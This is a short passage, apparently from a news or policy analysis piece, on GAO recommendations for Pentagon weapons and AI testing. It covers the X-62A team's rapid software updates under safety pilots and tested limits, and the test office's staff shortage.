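In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the department's test policies, partly so that troops could get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO argued in its October report that responsible development helps troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently". On this view, soldiers won't use a weapon they don't trust, however early it arrives.

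Hegseth's argument is a stronger case for faster tests than for a smaller test office. The X-62A team could change its software almost daily because it had safety pilots, engineers who examined each flight, and limits that had already been tested. A force that wants weekly updates for thousands of drones would need more testers, better records, and people who understand electronic warfare, one of the fields in which the test office now lacks expertise.

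In October, GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22.
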